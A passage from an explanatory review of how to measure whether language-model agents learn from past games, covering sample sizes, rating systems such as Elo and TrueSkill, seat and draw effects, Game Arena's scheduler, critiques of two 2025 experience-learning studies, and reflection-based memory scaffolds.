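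Repeating the same task creates a similar problem. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, DeepSeek and Gemini models each attempted 80 simulated worlds three times. The correlation between attempts at the same world was 0.66 for DeepSeek and 0.69 for Gemini, so three attempts at one world gave about as much evidence as 1.3 attempts at different worlds. Deals in a card game probably differ less in difficulty than scientific problems do, but replaying a few deals many times still provides less evidence than playing the same number of games with different deals.

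The simplest remedy is to calculate one learning gain per run and treat the runs as the data. If these gains have a standard deviation of s points, detecting an average gain of δ points with 80% power takes about 7.84 × s² / δ² runs, each with its own control. For a standard deviation of 15 points and a gain of 10, that means about 18 runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives similar advice for agent benchmarks in general. With typical variation between runs, each agent needs about nine runs to detect an improvement of two percentage points and 36 to detect an improvement of one.

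Copies of the same model do not provide independent results when they play together as opponents or teammates. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), copies of one model talked to each other for 30 rounds, and their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire drifted. The answers also drifted when the copies wrote alone, but less than after interaction. The paper recommends calculating uncertainty across independent simulations rather than across the agents inside one. A game played by four copies therefore counts as one observation rather than four.

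Poker on Game Arena is a good example of how to handle dependent games. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), models play in blocks of 100 hands. They see every earlier hand in the block, including the opponent's cards, and start the next block with an empty history. Since the chips reset after each hand, each hand is an episode and each block is a run.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues estimate the margins of error with a bootstrap, which repeats a calculation on many random samples of the data to see how much the answer varies. They sample whole blocks of hands instead of single hands, which preserves the dependence between hands.

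Poker still needs very large samples. After 180,000 hands, GPT-5.2 had won 47 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% interval from 40 to 54. PokerBattle, an earlier contest between language models, had only about 3,800 hands per model. A sample that small would widen the interval to about 48 big blinds per 100 hands in each direction, enough to hide most of the differences among the ten models on Game Arena.

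### Percentage changes from a low base

Suppose an agent wins 2 of 50 games without experience and 5 of 50 with it. Its win rate rises by 150%, but it wins only three more games, which could easily be luck. If another agent goes from 30 wins to 40 over the same number of games, its win rate rises by only 33%, but this is much stronger evidence of learning.

Weak models are especially likely to show large percentage gains because they start with few wins. For an agent like Haiku that starts with none, the percentage gain is undefined. It is safer to report both win rates, the difference in percentage points and the number of games.

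### How ratings work

When many agents play one another, researchers usually summarise the results as ratings. The best-known system is the one that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a draw. Equal ratings give an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

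After each game, the system adds K × (S − E) to the player's rating, where S is the actual score, E is the expected score, and K is a constant that the operator chooses. If K is 32 and two equally rated players meet, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A player who beats an opponent rated 200 points higher gains about 24.

The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula but is fitted to all the results at once, to find the ratings that make those results most likely. In its original form, each player has a strength γ, and A beats B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). The formula 400 × log₁₀ γ converts a strength to Elo points.

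Neither system measures learning well. Bradley–Terry ignores the order of the games, so it can hide steady improvement just as a total score can. Elo ratings follow changes over time, but a high K makes them fluctuate with luck, and a low K makes them slow to reflect a real change. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison of rating systems for language models in which Elo rankings depended heavily on such settings. Bradley–Terry could be accurate, but only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a relative of Elo common in e-sports, was usually the most consistent.

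TextArena uses TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games and that can handle teams and games with more than two players. TrueSkill describes each player's skill by a bell curve with a mean μ, the estimated skill, and a standard deviation σ, the uncertainty in that estimate. Each result shifts μ, by more when σ is large, and σ usually shrinks as the player completes more games. Some leaderboards rank players by μ − 3σ to avoid overrating newcomers. A player can then rise in the ranking simply because playing more games has reduced σ.

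Ratings do offer a fairer way to compare gains from different starting points. Against the same opponent, a rise from 2% to 4% corresponds to about 124 Elo points, and a rise from 50% to 60% to only about 70. A small gain by a very weak agent may therefore reflect more improvement than the percentage points suggest, but it takes many games to show that the gain is real.

### Why ratings need fixed opponents

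Expected scores depend only on the differences between players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the expected scores unchanged, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose to set the lowest-rated chess model's rating to zero.

Ratings do not show progress that all players share. Suppose that three agents practise against one another and each gains 150 points of true strength. A fourth player, a script with a strength of 1,000, never changes.

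| Agent | Strength before | Strength after | Win rate against the script before | Win rate against the script after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,150 | 50% | 70% |
| B | 1,100 | 1,250 | 64% | 81% |
| C | 1,200 | 1,350 | 76% | 88% |

C beats A in 76% of their games both before and after the practice. Since the results among the three agents stay the same, no rating system could detect the improvement from those results alone, but the games against the script clearly show it.

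An unchanged player's rating can also shift. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Game Arena's overall leaderboard, which grew from 23 models to 39. It held the average rating of 15 unchanged models constant, but GPT-5.5 still fell by 27 points and GPT-5.4 mini rose by 19. GPT-5.5's original 95% interval was only about nine points either way, because such intervals cover luck in the games but not changes in which models are compared.

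Eight other models received an updated scaffold between the two versions, and their ratings all rose, by 21 to 101 points. The field also changed, so the scaffold may not have caused the whole rise. But most of the rises were much larger than any change among the 15 unchanged models, so a rising rating on a live platform may be due more to the scaffold than to learning.

A learning experiment therefore needs at least some opponents that stay fixed. *BotzoneBench* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models against conventional game programs from Botzone, a platform with more than 200,000 of them. The programs are arranged in levels of increasing strength. The lowest level plays random legal moves, and each higher level typically beats the one below in 70% to 90% of games. Scores against these programs can be compared a year later as long as the programs and the rules stay the same.

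Fixed opponents also reduce the number of pairings needed. A complete tournament among 39 models has 741 pairings, and adding another model creates 39 more. With a ladder, a new model only has to play the programs. But each model played each program only 32 times in games like chess and 64 times in games like poker. With 32 games and no draws, the standard error of a win rate can be as high as nine percentage points. That is precise enough to place a model roughly on the ladder, but not to detect a small learning gain.

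### When no single ranking is right

Elo and Bradley–Terry both assume that a single number can describe each player's strength. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual counterexample, because its moves beat one another in a cycle. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) argues that real games tend to combine such cycles with ordinary differences in skill.

Suppose player A beats player B in 80% of their games, B beats player C in 80%, and C beats A in 80%. If every pair plays equally often, each player wins half of its games and all three get the same rating. The ratings then predict a 50% win rate in every pairing, although one player in each pair wins 80% of the games.

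The ratings also depend on who plays whom. Suppose A and B play 80 games, while each of them plays C only ten times. A now wins 66 of its 90 games, and the Bradley–Terry model puts it 187 points above B, with C halfway between. The model predicts that A will beat C 63% of the time, but A wins only 20% of those games. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves more generally that when results do not fit a single scale, long-run Elo ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets.

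When a learning agent changes its style, it can look as if its strength has changed. If agent A's notes lead it to play like agent C, it will start beating the opponents that C beats and losing to those that beat C. Its rating will rise or fall depending on which of these opponents are more common in the field, even if the new style is no better overall.

Ratings can mislead even without a cycle. Suppose that A beats B in 51% of games and C in 60%, while B beats C in 99%. A wins most of its games against each opponent, but if every pair plays the same number of games, B gets the highest rating because it beats C far more often than A does. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) analyses cases like this, where a clear order exists but Elo ratings do not reflect it.

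Game Arena's poker results show that a single ranking can hide head-to-head results. GPT-5 mini came last by a wide margin, losing 95 big blinds per 100 hands. Yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash Preview, both of which ranked above it. This may be partly because the ranking counts chips rather than matches, so a model can win often and still lose many chips overall.

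Some rating systems give each player several numbers to represent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. For a learning experiment with few opponents, a table of results against each one is easier to understand and loses less information.

### Seats and draws

Many games favour one seat. In Dark Hex, a board game where players cannot see each other's stones, the player who moved first won 61.6% of 2,424 games on Game Arena. Suppose an agent with notes and a fresh-start control are equally skilled and face opponents of the same skill. If the agent with notes happens to move first in 60% of its games and the control in 40%, the agent with notes will win about 52% of its games and the control about 48%. The difference of nearly five percentage points would look like a gain from learning.

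Evaluations usually have each pair of opponents play in both seats. *Skill Issue* (2026), which compares how well models play TextArena games in different languages, does this so that the first player's advantage in games like tic-tac-toe does not affect the comparison. In chess on Game Arena, each pair of models plays 40 games, half with each colour.

Card games also need a way to control for the luck of the deal. Game Arena uses duplicate poker, in which the players go through the same 100 deals twice and swap seats and cards the second time. Some luck remains because the two sequences diverge as soon as someone bets differently. Plomecka and colleagues found that accounting for the mirrored pairs narrowed the margins of error by about 10% in poker and 12% in a bargaining game. Playing roughly a quarter more games would give the same improvement.

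An agent that keeps its memory between the two versions of a mirrored game may recognise the deals and know what its opponent is holding. The two versions should therefore be in separate runs.

Draws usually count as half a win, so an agent that wins half of its games and loses the other half scores 50%, the same as an agent that draws every game. An agent that learned from experience to avoid risks could move from the first pattern to the second without changing its score. Reporting wins, draws and losses separately reveals the change.

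Draws also reduce the margin of error. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol played 40 games of the Coin Game, a team game on Game Arena, and each won seven and drew 26. The formula for win rates gives a standard error of 7.9 points for their scores of 50%. The correct figure is 4.7 points, because a draw is closer to the average score than a win or a loss.

### Games that end early

Some games end because a player repeatedly makes illegal moves or takes too long. If f is the share of games that the agent loses this way, g is the share that its opponent loses this way, and w is the agent's win rate in the remaining games, then with no draws

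win rate = g + (1 − f − g) × w

For example, if w is 50% and g is 5%, reducing the agent's own failure rate from 20% to 5% raises its win rate from 42.5% to 50%.

*A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* builds this distinction into a statistical model. One part predicts whether a game ends early, and the other predicts a win, draw or loss if it does not. Both parts draw on the same small set of underlying skills, so each language model gets a profile of its reliability and proficiency. The study applies the method to about 38,000 TextArena matches, which cover 30 games, 57 language models and human players. It uses the profiles to rank the models and to predict how well they solve mathematical problems. In a learning experiment, the same split could separate gains in reliability from gains in proficiency.

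Discarding the games that end early would not achieve this, because failures do not happen at random. In chess on Game Arena, a model is not given a list of legal moves, and it loses if it fails to make a legal move in four attempts. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 often needed more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. The models mostly failed in complicated later positions, for example by leaving their king in check.

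Removing unfinished games would make a weak model look better than it is. It could also hide learning, because an agent whose notes help it survive difficult positions would finish more of its hardest games, which could lower its win rate in finished games.

Rules for failed moves differ between tests as well. In Game Arena's poker games, a second illegal action in a row becomes a check or a fold, so the game continues. *Skill Issue* gives models a chance to correct an invalid action before they lose. BotzoneBench lists the legal moves in the prompt and replays games that end because of network failures or other technical errors.

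Replaying a game that timed out is reasonable when the network caused the delay. But a prompt full of earlier games may also make a model slower to answer. If the experienced agent times out more often for this reason, replaying those games would hide a disadvantage of experience. Researchers should therefore count time-outs separately in each condition, even if they replay the games.

### Scheduling games on Game Arena

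Game Arena's combined ranking now covers ten games. As of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361 and Claude Fable 5.2 with 356. Carbon's 63-point lead over Argon corresponds to an expected score of about 59%. The intervals for Argon and Fable overlap, so their order is uncertain.

The platform began with a single-elimination chess exhibition among eight models. The format is entertaining, but a model with a 60% chance of winning each match would win all three rounds only 22% of the time. Google therefore did not use it for the rankings. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the rankings were to come from every model playing every other, with over a hundred matches per pair.

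Playing every pair equally often wastes games on obvious mismatches. Plomecka and colleagues describe a scheduler that concentrates on pairs whose order is still uncertain. For each game, it fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results so far and calculates

q = Φ(|d| / √V)

for each pair, where d is the estimated difference in strength, V is the variance of that estimate, and Φ converts the ratio into a probability using the normal distribution. A q of 0.5 means that either model could be stronger, and a q near 1 means that the order is almost certain.

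Once q exceeds 0.95, the scheduler lowers the target number of matches for the pair. Most games on Game Arena start with a target of 20 matches in each seat order. The target falls to 15 at a q of 0.98 and to nine at 0.99. It rises again if later results make the pair's ranking less certain.

Across 39 models, the scheduler used 147,015 matches instead of 384,200, which cut the cost from $3.8 million to $1.4 million. Plomecka and colleagues also tested it on an earlier chess tournament in which 18 models had played all 6,120 scheduled games. The scheduler needed an average of 1,462 games to put 98.9% of the pairs in the same order as the full tournament. Spreading the same number of games evenly put 97.9% in the same order. But for the six closest pairs, the scheduler agreed with the full tournament only 75% of the time.

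The ratings are less reliable than the ranking. In the chess test, the scheduler's ratings were slightly further from the full tournament's ratings than the even schedule's were. In simulations that removed each model and added it back, the top three models ended 61 to 71 points below their original ratings because the scheduler matched them mostly with close opponents. This fits the Michigan finding that uneven numbers of comparisons can distort Bradley–Terry ratings.

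A scheduler like this works well for finding out which of two models is stronger, since it can stop when the answer is clear. A study of learning also has to measure how large a gain is, and stopping early makes that estimate less precise. Game Arena's scheduler assumes that each entrant's strength is constant, and a model with a new scaffold enters as a new competitor. If an agent carried notes from match to match, the scheduler would combine its early and late results into one rating, and might stop scheduling games against an opponent just as the agent was learning to beat it.

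## Do models play better when given their earlier games, or notes on them?

Two research teams tested this in June 2025. One put records of a model's past games into its prompt, and the other had the model write itself a short strategy guide after five games. The models they used, such as Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The experiments are still useful because both compare the same model with and without information from its past games. One also includes a rules-only control and human players.

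### Three past games in the prompt

The experiment in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* used six two-player games from TextArena: Checkers, poker, Stratego, Tic Tac Toe, Ultimate Tic Tac Toe, and Truth and Deception. In Stratego, players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces, and each tries to capture the other's hidden flag. In Truth and Deception, one player tries to persuade the other to choose the false statement from a pair. Ultimate Tic Tac Toe has nine small boards, and each move determines where the opponent can play next.

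The opponent was always Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. The researchers tested four models from the same family against it, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, so the largest played a copy of itself. Each model played 20 matches of each game in each condition. In the condition with experience, the prompt included three earlier games that the model had picked.

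| Model | Game | Win rate without past games | Win rate with past games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Checkers | 30% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Stratego | 45% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Stratego | 60% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Truth and Deception | 60% | 90% |

None of these changes is large enough to rule out luck. If past games made no difference, a gap as wide as the 32B model's gain in Stratego, from 12 wins to 16, would occur about 30% of the time. A gap as wide as its gain in Truth and Deception, from 12 wins to 18, would occur about 6% of the time, but the experiment included 24 such comparisons, so one gap of that size would not be surprising.

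The pattern across model sizes is better evidence because such a consistent trend is unlikely to be due to chance. When given records of past matches, the 1.5B model generally did worse in all six games, the 7B model had mixed results, and the 14B and 32B models improved in most games. The researchers suggest that small models cannot pick out what matters in a long record and treat the record as noise. Even the 32B model improved only modestly in Ultimate Tic Tac Toe.

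The uncertainty is probably larger than these calculations imply. The paper calls the 20 matches independent, but a match played with records of earlier matches depends on those matches by design.

The same paper includes something close to a rules-only control. Before any games were played, Qwen2.5-32B wrote a page of strategy for each game, with a few principles, good opening moves, patterns to look for and mistakes to avoid. The four models then played the same six games against the same opponent, with and without these pages.

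The results with advice look similar to those with past games. The 1.5B model did worse in every game, while the 14B and 32B models did better in most. The largest gains came in games such as Stratego and Truth and Deception, where past games also helped the 32B model substantially. The 32B model's advice came from an identical model that had not played at all.

This makes it hard to attribute the 32B model's gains to experience. The model may have learned something about the opponent from past games, or the games may only have prompted it to think harder about strategy, as a page of general advice also did. The researchers would have needed to compare past games with general advice directly, using far more than 20 matches in each condition, to tell which.

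How model size affects the ability to use advice is also less clear than it appears from the games. In six sets of puzzles and simulated tasks, Qwen2.5-72B wrote hints for models with 7 to 72 billion weights. The hints raised the 7B model's scores by about three percentage points on average and the 72B model's by about one. On logic-grid puzzles, the 7B model went from 36% to 42% and the 72B model from 54% to 57%. Small models can evidently use some kinds of advice, at least when they have 7 billion weights or more and the task leaves them room to improve.

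### When more examples stop helping

Three games are not much experience. The paper tests the effect of adding more examples, but it uses mathematics problems instead of games. The researchers gave four small models varying numbers of solved problems and then asked them to solve new ones, repeating each test 20 times. Every model's accuracy rose at first and then declined as the number of examples grew.

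In further tests, two versions of Qwen2.5 built for very long prompts were given up to 1,300 examples. The accuracy of both dropped sharply beyond about 900, though the version with 14 billion weights did better than the one with 7 billion throughout.

Putting three examples in the prompt worked as well as training the model on 5,000 of the same kind. With more data, the trained model kept improving, while the model with examples in its prompt got worse. The paper calls language models good "few-shot" learners but poor "many-shot" ones, where a shot is one example.

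The researchers offer two possible reasons for the decline. A model may be unable to attend properly to so much text, or the extra examples may interfere with its ability to generalise. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it has no control with irrelevant text of the same length.

A peak like this can mislead anyone who tests only one amount of experience, and studies of the same agent can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose that the first n games in a prompt raise the win rate by 10 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) percentage points, so that each game helps a little less than the one before, but that each game also lowers it by 0.3 points by making the prompt longer. The net effect is a gain of about 4 points with three games, a gain of about 6 with nine, and a loss of about 2 with 40.

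It is unclear how well the mathematics result carries over to games. The solved problems came from a model specialised in mathematics, whereas an agent's own games include its mistakes, so the games should be worse examples. On the other hand, an agent can learn little about one mathematics problem from the solution to another, while a tenth game against the same opponent may reveal a habit that the first nine did not.

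The number 900 is also specific to those two models and those problems. In Continual Learning Bench, which used newer models, keeping the whole history in the prompt gave the best results overall, though its sequences never exceeded 120 problems. Newer models can probably use more history before it hurts their performance, but there may still be a limit.

### LearnArena

The paper also introduces LearnArena, a benchmark meant to measure a model's general ability to learn. It covers eight TextArena games. Four are from the earlier experiment (Checkers, Stratego, Tic Tac Toe, and Truth and Deception), and the others are the word games Spelling Bee and Word Chains, the card game Spite and Malice, and the board game Tak. Ten models each play 20 matches of every game against Qwen2.5-32B.

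Qwen2.5-32B writes the tested model a summary of the rules, including legal moves and basic strategy. The tested model then picks three of its earlier games, gets suggestions on them from Qwen2.5-32B, and also analyses them on its own. Finally, it plays against Qwen2.5-32B, the same model that advised it.

LearnArena reports each model's results as a single win rate. GPT-4o comes first and Qwen3-14B second, with an average of 0.60, while Mistral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie for last at 0.34. But no model plays without the help, so the win rates cannot show whether GPT-4o learned more than the others or played better from the start.

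The results also can't show which kind of help mattered. An appendix presents the separate prompts as a way to evaluate each kind of learning independently, but the results combine the different kinds. The prompts for the coach's advice and the model's own analysis even list the same four things to cover: principles, moves to consider, moves to avoid and patterns to watch for.

The closest thing to a control in LearnArena is Qwen2.5-32B's own score, because its opponent is a copy of itself without earlier games or notes. Its average win rate is 0.51. If the help were useful and the two seats equally good, it should have won clearly more than half of its games. But the tested model always plays as Player-1, which may be a disadvantage in some games. Qwen2.5-32B's win rate ranges from 0.09 in Tic Tac Toe, where draws may also lower it, to 0.83 in Truth and Deception, where the two players have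 different roles.

Adding the missing conditions would not be difficult. A full set of results for ten models takes 1,600 matches. Running the benchmark once with no help and once with each kind of help alone would take 6,400 matches and show how much each model gains from each kind.

The preprint also reports GPT-4o's average win rate inconsistently. The text gives 0.70, the results table and an appendix give 0.75, and the eight win rates in the table average 0.77. GPT-4o ranks first with any of these averages, so the discrepancy is mostly a sign of careless reporting.

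More seriously, some of the win rates in the table are impossible if each comes from 20 matches. Without draws, every win rate would be a multiple of 0.05, but 36 of the 80 are not. Counting draws as half a win would also allow multiples of 0.025, but 14 still don't fit, such as GPT-4o's 0.71 in Tak. Twelve wins in 17 matches would give 0.71, so the researchers may have left some matches out. The 11% for Checkers in the earlier experiment is also impossible with 20 matches.

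The paper does not explain why some matches are missing. If they ended in illegal moves or technical failures, leaving them out could have distorted the comparison between models.

The researchers argue that LearnArena measures something new because it ranks models differently from nine other benchmarks. The strongest correlations are 0.66, with a test of general knowledge and a test of following instructions, and several are near zero. But skill at Checkers or luck could make the rankings differ just as well as learning ability could. With ten models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.66 runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.9.

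### Notes written after five games

The other study from June 2025, *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), is better designed to separate experience from advice. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 under four conditions: with only the rules, with a strategy the model had written from the rules, with a strategy it had written from the rules and five games, and with a strategy written by a person.

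The researchers chose written strategies over complete game records after a pilot study. The complete records took more compute to process and led to worse play. An average game of Who is Undercover took up 2,356 tokens, including the model's reflections on it, so a context window of 32,768 tokens would hold only 13 games. Five games came to about 12,000 tokens, while the strategy that a model wrote from them averaged 261.

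Twenty Questions has no opponent. The model tries to identify a secret word from a list of 157 by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions, which another copy of the same model answers. Its score depends on how early it guesses the word. Under the standard formula for this measure, which is called NDCG, a correct guess on question r scores

1 / log₂(r + 1)

and a failure scores 0. A guess on question 7 is worth 0.33, and a guess on question 20 is worth 0.23. A player who could split the remaining words in half every time would need seven or eight questions to narrow the list down to one.

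Each score in the table is the average over 32 games.

| Strategy in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.264 | 0.264 |
| Written by the model from the rules | 0.220 | 0.137 | 0.203 |
| Written by the model from the rules and five games | 0.256 | 0.281 | 0.275 |
| Written by a person | 0.271 | 0.262 | 0.276 |

Strategies based on five games raised all three scores by only 4% to 6%. GPT-4o's gain would have disappeared if it had missed two more of its 32 words, assuming it found those two on the last question. The study gives no margins of error for these scores.

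The strategies written from the rules alone made every model play worse, and Claude's score fell by almost half. Wang and colleagues traced this to how the models phrased their questions. These strategies contained sample questions with examples in brackets, such as asking whether the word is a living thing and then listing animals and plants. The models copied this style throughout the game, which led to worse questions. The result is therefore weaker evidence for the value of experience than it first appears, even though the same model wrote both kinds of strategy.

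The rules-only control therefore measured the effect of a bad writing habit, putting examples in the strategies, as well as the effect of lacking experience. If the researchers had told the models to leave examples out, the strategies written from the rules might have worked about as well as those written after five games. The fairest estimate of the gain from experience in this game is probably the small difference between playing with a strategy written after five games and playing with none.

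After five games, the models wrote sensible but familiar strategies. Claude's was to ask first whether the object was man-made, then remove about half of the remaining words with each question. DeepSeek's also recommended halving the list. This advice was probably in the models' training data, so the games may only have prompted them to recall it.

### Who is Undercover

In the study's competitive game, Who is Undercover, one player receives a slightly different secret word from everyone else, such as "milk" instead of "soy milk". Nobody knows at first who the odd one out is. The players take turns giving clues and then vote to eliminate someone. The odd one out wins by surviving until only three players remain, and the others win by voting that player out.

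All the players in a game were copies of the same model, so the tested agent could not gain by getting used to another model's style. However, the win rates of different models are not comparable, because each model faced different opponents.

Wang and colleagues report that strategies based on five games raised the win rate by 10% for GPT-4o, 25% for Claude and 12.5% for DeepSeek. The table shows the published win rates as wins out of 32 games.

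| Strategy in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3 | Total out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| Written by the model from the rules | 2 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Written by the model from the rules and five games | 5.5 | 5 | 9 | 19.5 |
| Written by a person | 6 | 11 | 13 | 30 |

With experience, GPT-4o won half a game more per 32 games, and Claude and DeepSeek each won one more. (GPT-4o's figure probably averages more than 32 games, for example 11 wins in 64, because it includes a half win.) Reliably detecting a rise as small as Claude's, from 12.5% to 15.6%, would take about 1,900 games in each condition. These results are compatible with a modest gain, no gain or a loss.

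Claude won ten games with the strategy it wrote from the rules before playing, but only five with the one it wrote after playing five games. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did better with the strategies they wrote after playing. Across all three models, strategies written from the rules did no better than having no strategy, and the differences between the models could be due to chance.

Only the human-written strategy clearly seems to help. It raised the total from 17 wins to 30, and luck would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20. Every model improved with it, so the models could use good advice in this game, but they were worse at working out that advice from their own games.

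The content of the strategies may explain this. All three models began their strategies with the tip that a player whose word fits badly with several others' clues is probably the odd one out. This tip is in the game's instructions, so the models were repeating something they were told before they played. The human strategy also includes it, but adds that a player should try to guess the other secret word, since the two words are always related. A player who knows both words can give clues that fit either one. Among the models, only DeepSeek included this idea.

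Small changes in wording can also affect play in this game. When the instructions called the odd one out "undercover", the models often rejected the conclusion that they had this role. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had the word "milk" while four other players were clearly describing soy milk, and it still concluded that it was an ordinary player. When the instructions called the role "the difference" instead, it identified its role at once. The researchers used this neutral name in their experiments. A strategy could change a model's win rate just by using one name or the other, even if it contained no lesson from the model's games.

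### Fifty games in a row

Five games may be too few to learn much from, so Wang and colleagues had each model play 50 rounds of Twenty Questions while revising its strategy. They compared this with the same model playing without a strategy, and ran each condition three times.

Claude did better with its growing strategy than without it, especially in the first five rounds, but the gap narrowed later. GPT-4o scored about the same with and without experience at first, then slightly better with it after 15 to 20 rounds. DeepSeek's score with experience declined after five rounds, while its score without experience stayed level. Wang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may have added errors when it revised its strategy, and that these errors may have built up.

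These curves need careful reading because they show a running average of every score so far:

R(t) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ) / t

where rₜ is the average score in round t. A running average changes slowly, and early rounds influence it to the end. Suppose that a strategy adds 0.05 to the score in each of rounds 2 to 6 and nothing after that. The gap between the two curves is then about 0.04 after round 6 and still 0.005 after round 50, although the strategy has been useless for 44 rounds.

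A strategy that added 0.05 in every round would produce a gap that grew towards 0.05. Claude's gap narrowed, so its strategy helped less in later rounds than in earlier ones, and perhaps not at all. Wang and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, which would make sense in a game where halving the list is most of what there is to learn. Claude could also have been lucky in the first few rounds. A graph of the average score in each block of ten rounds would have made it easier to tell which explanation is right.

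None of the three models showed the steady improvement we would hope for from an agent that learns as it plays. The differences between the models are also uncertain, because there were only three runs per condition.

### Eight human players

For comparison, Wang and colleagues paid eight undergraduate and doctoral students $10 each to play 20 rounds of Twenty Questions, which took one to two hours. After 20 rounds, all eight had a higher average score than Claude, the best of the three models. Several came close to the score of a player who halves the list of possible answers with every question, while others had more uneven results.

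Wang and colleagues conclude that people learn this game faster than models do. The scores alone do not show this, because a person who played well from the first round and never improved would also finish ahead of Claude. They also report that people improved noticeably after a single game, which is evidence of fast learning, though some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task and the list of words.

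People also cannot go through a fresh-start control, because nobody can erase their memory of the previous round. A study could instead recruit far more than eight people, have some of them play only one round each, and compare their scores on each word with those of experienced players. Without that comparison, the eight-person study shows that the students played the game better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and suggests that they learned it faster.

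### Reasoning models

Wang and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. In Who is Undercover, o1's win rate fell from 30% to 20% when it used a strategy based on its own games, and R1's fell from 25% to zero. With the human-written strategy, o1 won 40% of its games and R1 won 20%.

The researchers conclude that reasoning models did not learn from experience. They note that R1's developers had warned that examples in the prompt consistently make it worse. This may explain R1's result, although a page of strategy is not quite the same as a set of examples. It does not explain why o1 did better with a person's advice but worse with its own. If the win rates come from 20 games, as the round numbers suggest, o1 won only two fewer games with its own strategy, which could easily be luck.

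Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 clearly played better in Learn2Play Bench when given their earlier episodes, so the conclusion does not hold for reasoning models in general.

### What the two studies establish

The strongest result the two studies share is that text about strategy can make a model play better or worse. The smallest Qwen model played worse when given either past games or advice, and all three models in Twenty Questions played worse when given strategies they had written from the rules. Agent designers therefore cannot assume that extra information will do no harm.

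The evidence that models gained from their own games is much weaker. All six comparisons in Wang and colleagues' two games showed gains, which would happen only one time in 64 if each result were equally likely to go up or down. But the gains were tiny, and when the study tried the method on problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, GPT-4o and DeepSeek got worse and Claude stayed the same. As with Asawa's example of a mathematics contest, the earlier problems may have contained little that could help with later ones.

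Both studies also leave open whether a model gained anything it could not have worked out from the rules. The larger Qwen models improved with advice written before any game, and so did Claude in Who is Undercover. Neither study shows that notes based on games help more than equally well-written notes based on the rules.

No later study appears to have repeated either experiment with newer models, but related tests have followed. *CATArena* (Fu, 2025) has agents write programs that compete in repeated tournaments, and treats their ability to learn separately from their skill at coding a strategy. The research institute Epoch AI has models repeatedly play the board game Earthborne Rangers. It found little sign of learning in its early experiments, though average scores have been above the human median since GPT-6 Astra.

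Epoch AI's test also suggests that newer models still benefit from a person's advice, though it is only a rough check. Epoch gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of. With the guide, they completed between 2 and 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives than with their own notes from ten playthroughs, but remained well below the expert's score of 20. Writing better notes would have solved only part of the problem for these models, unlike those in Who is Undercover, because they also struggled to play well with a good guide.

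## Which methods help agents carry lessons from one game to the next?

In the June 2025 experiments, models gained little from records of their past games or from a page of notes. Other researchers have built scaffolds that look for the cause of a failure, store lessons in searchable form or, in one case, directly change the probability of each move. Several of these scaffolds have produced much larger gains, but mostly in games without an opponent.

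### Reflections and stored lessons

Most later methods follow a pattern from *Reflexion* (2023). The agent attempts a task and receives a score, or just learns whether it succeeded. The model then writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the scaffold adds it to the prompt for the next attempt. *EvoTest* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that keeps trying to open a locked pantry. In its reflection, the agent identifies the mistake and writes that it should first find the key in the living room.

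In a text-based household simulation, agents with reflections beat strong alternatives by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds of learning. They also did 20% better on a set of reasoning questions and up to 11% better on programming tasks. The main weakness is that the model can misidentify which move caused a failure. The next prompt then contains bad advice, and nothing checks it before the agent uses it.

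*ReasoningBank* (2025) stores general lessons about strategy from both successes and failures. It also has the agent attempt a task several times and compare the attempts, which can reveal what made the difference. Suppose an agent plays the same poker hand four times and wins only the two times it raised early. The early raise is then a more likely cause of the wins than anything the four attempts had in common. The stored lessons steer new attempts in promising directions, and the paper reports better performance with less repeated exploration. An agent can replay the same hand in a practice program, but not against a real opponent in a tournament.

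### A rulebook and a playbook

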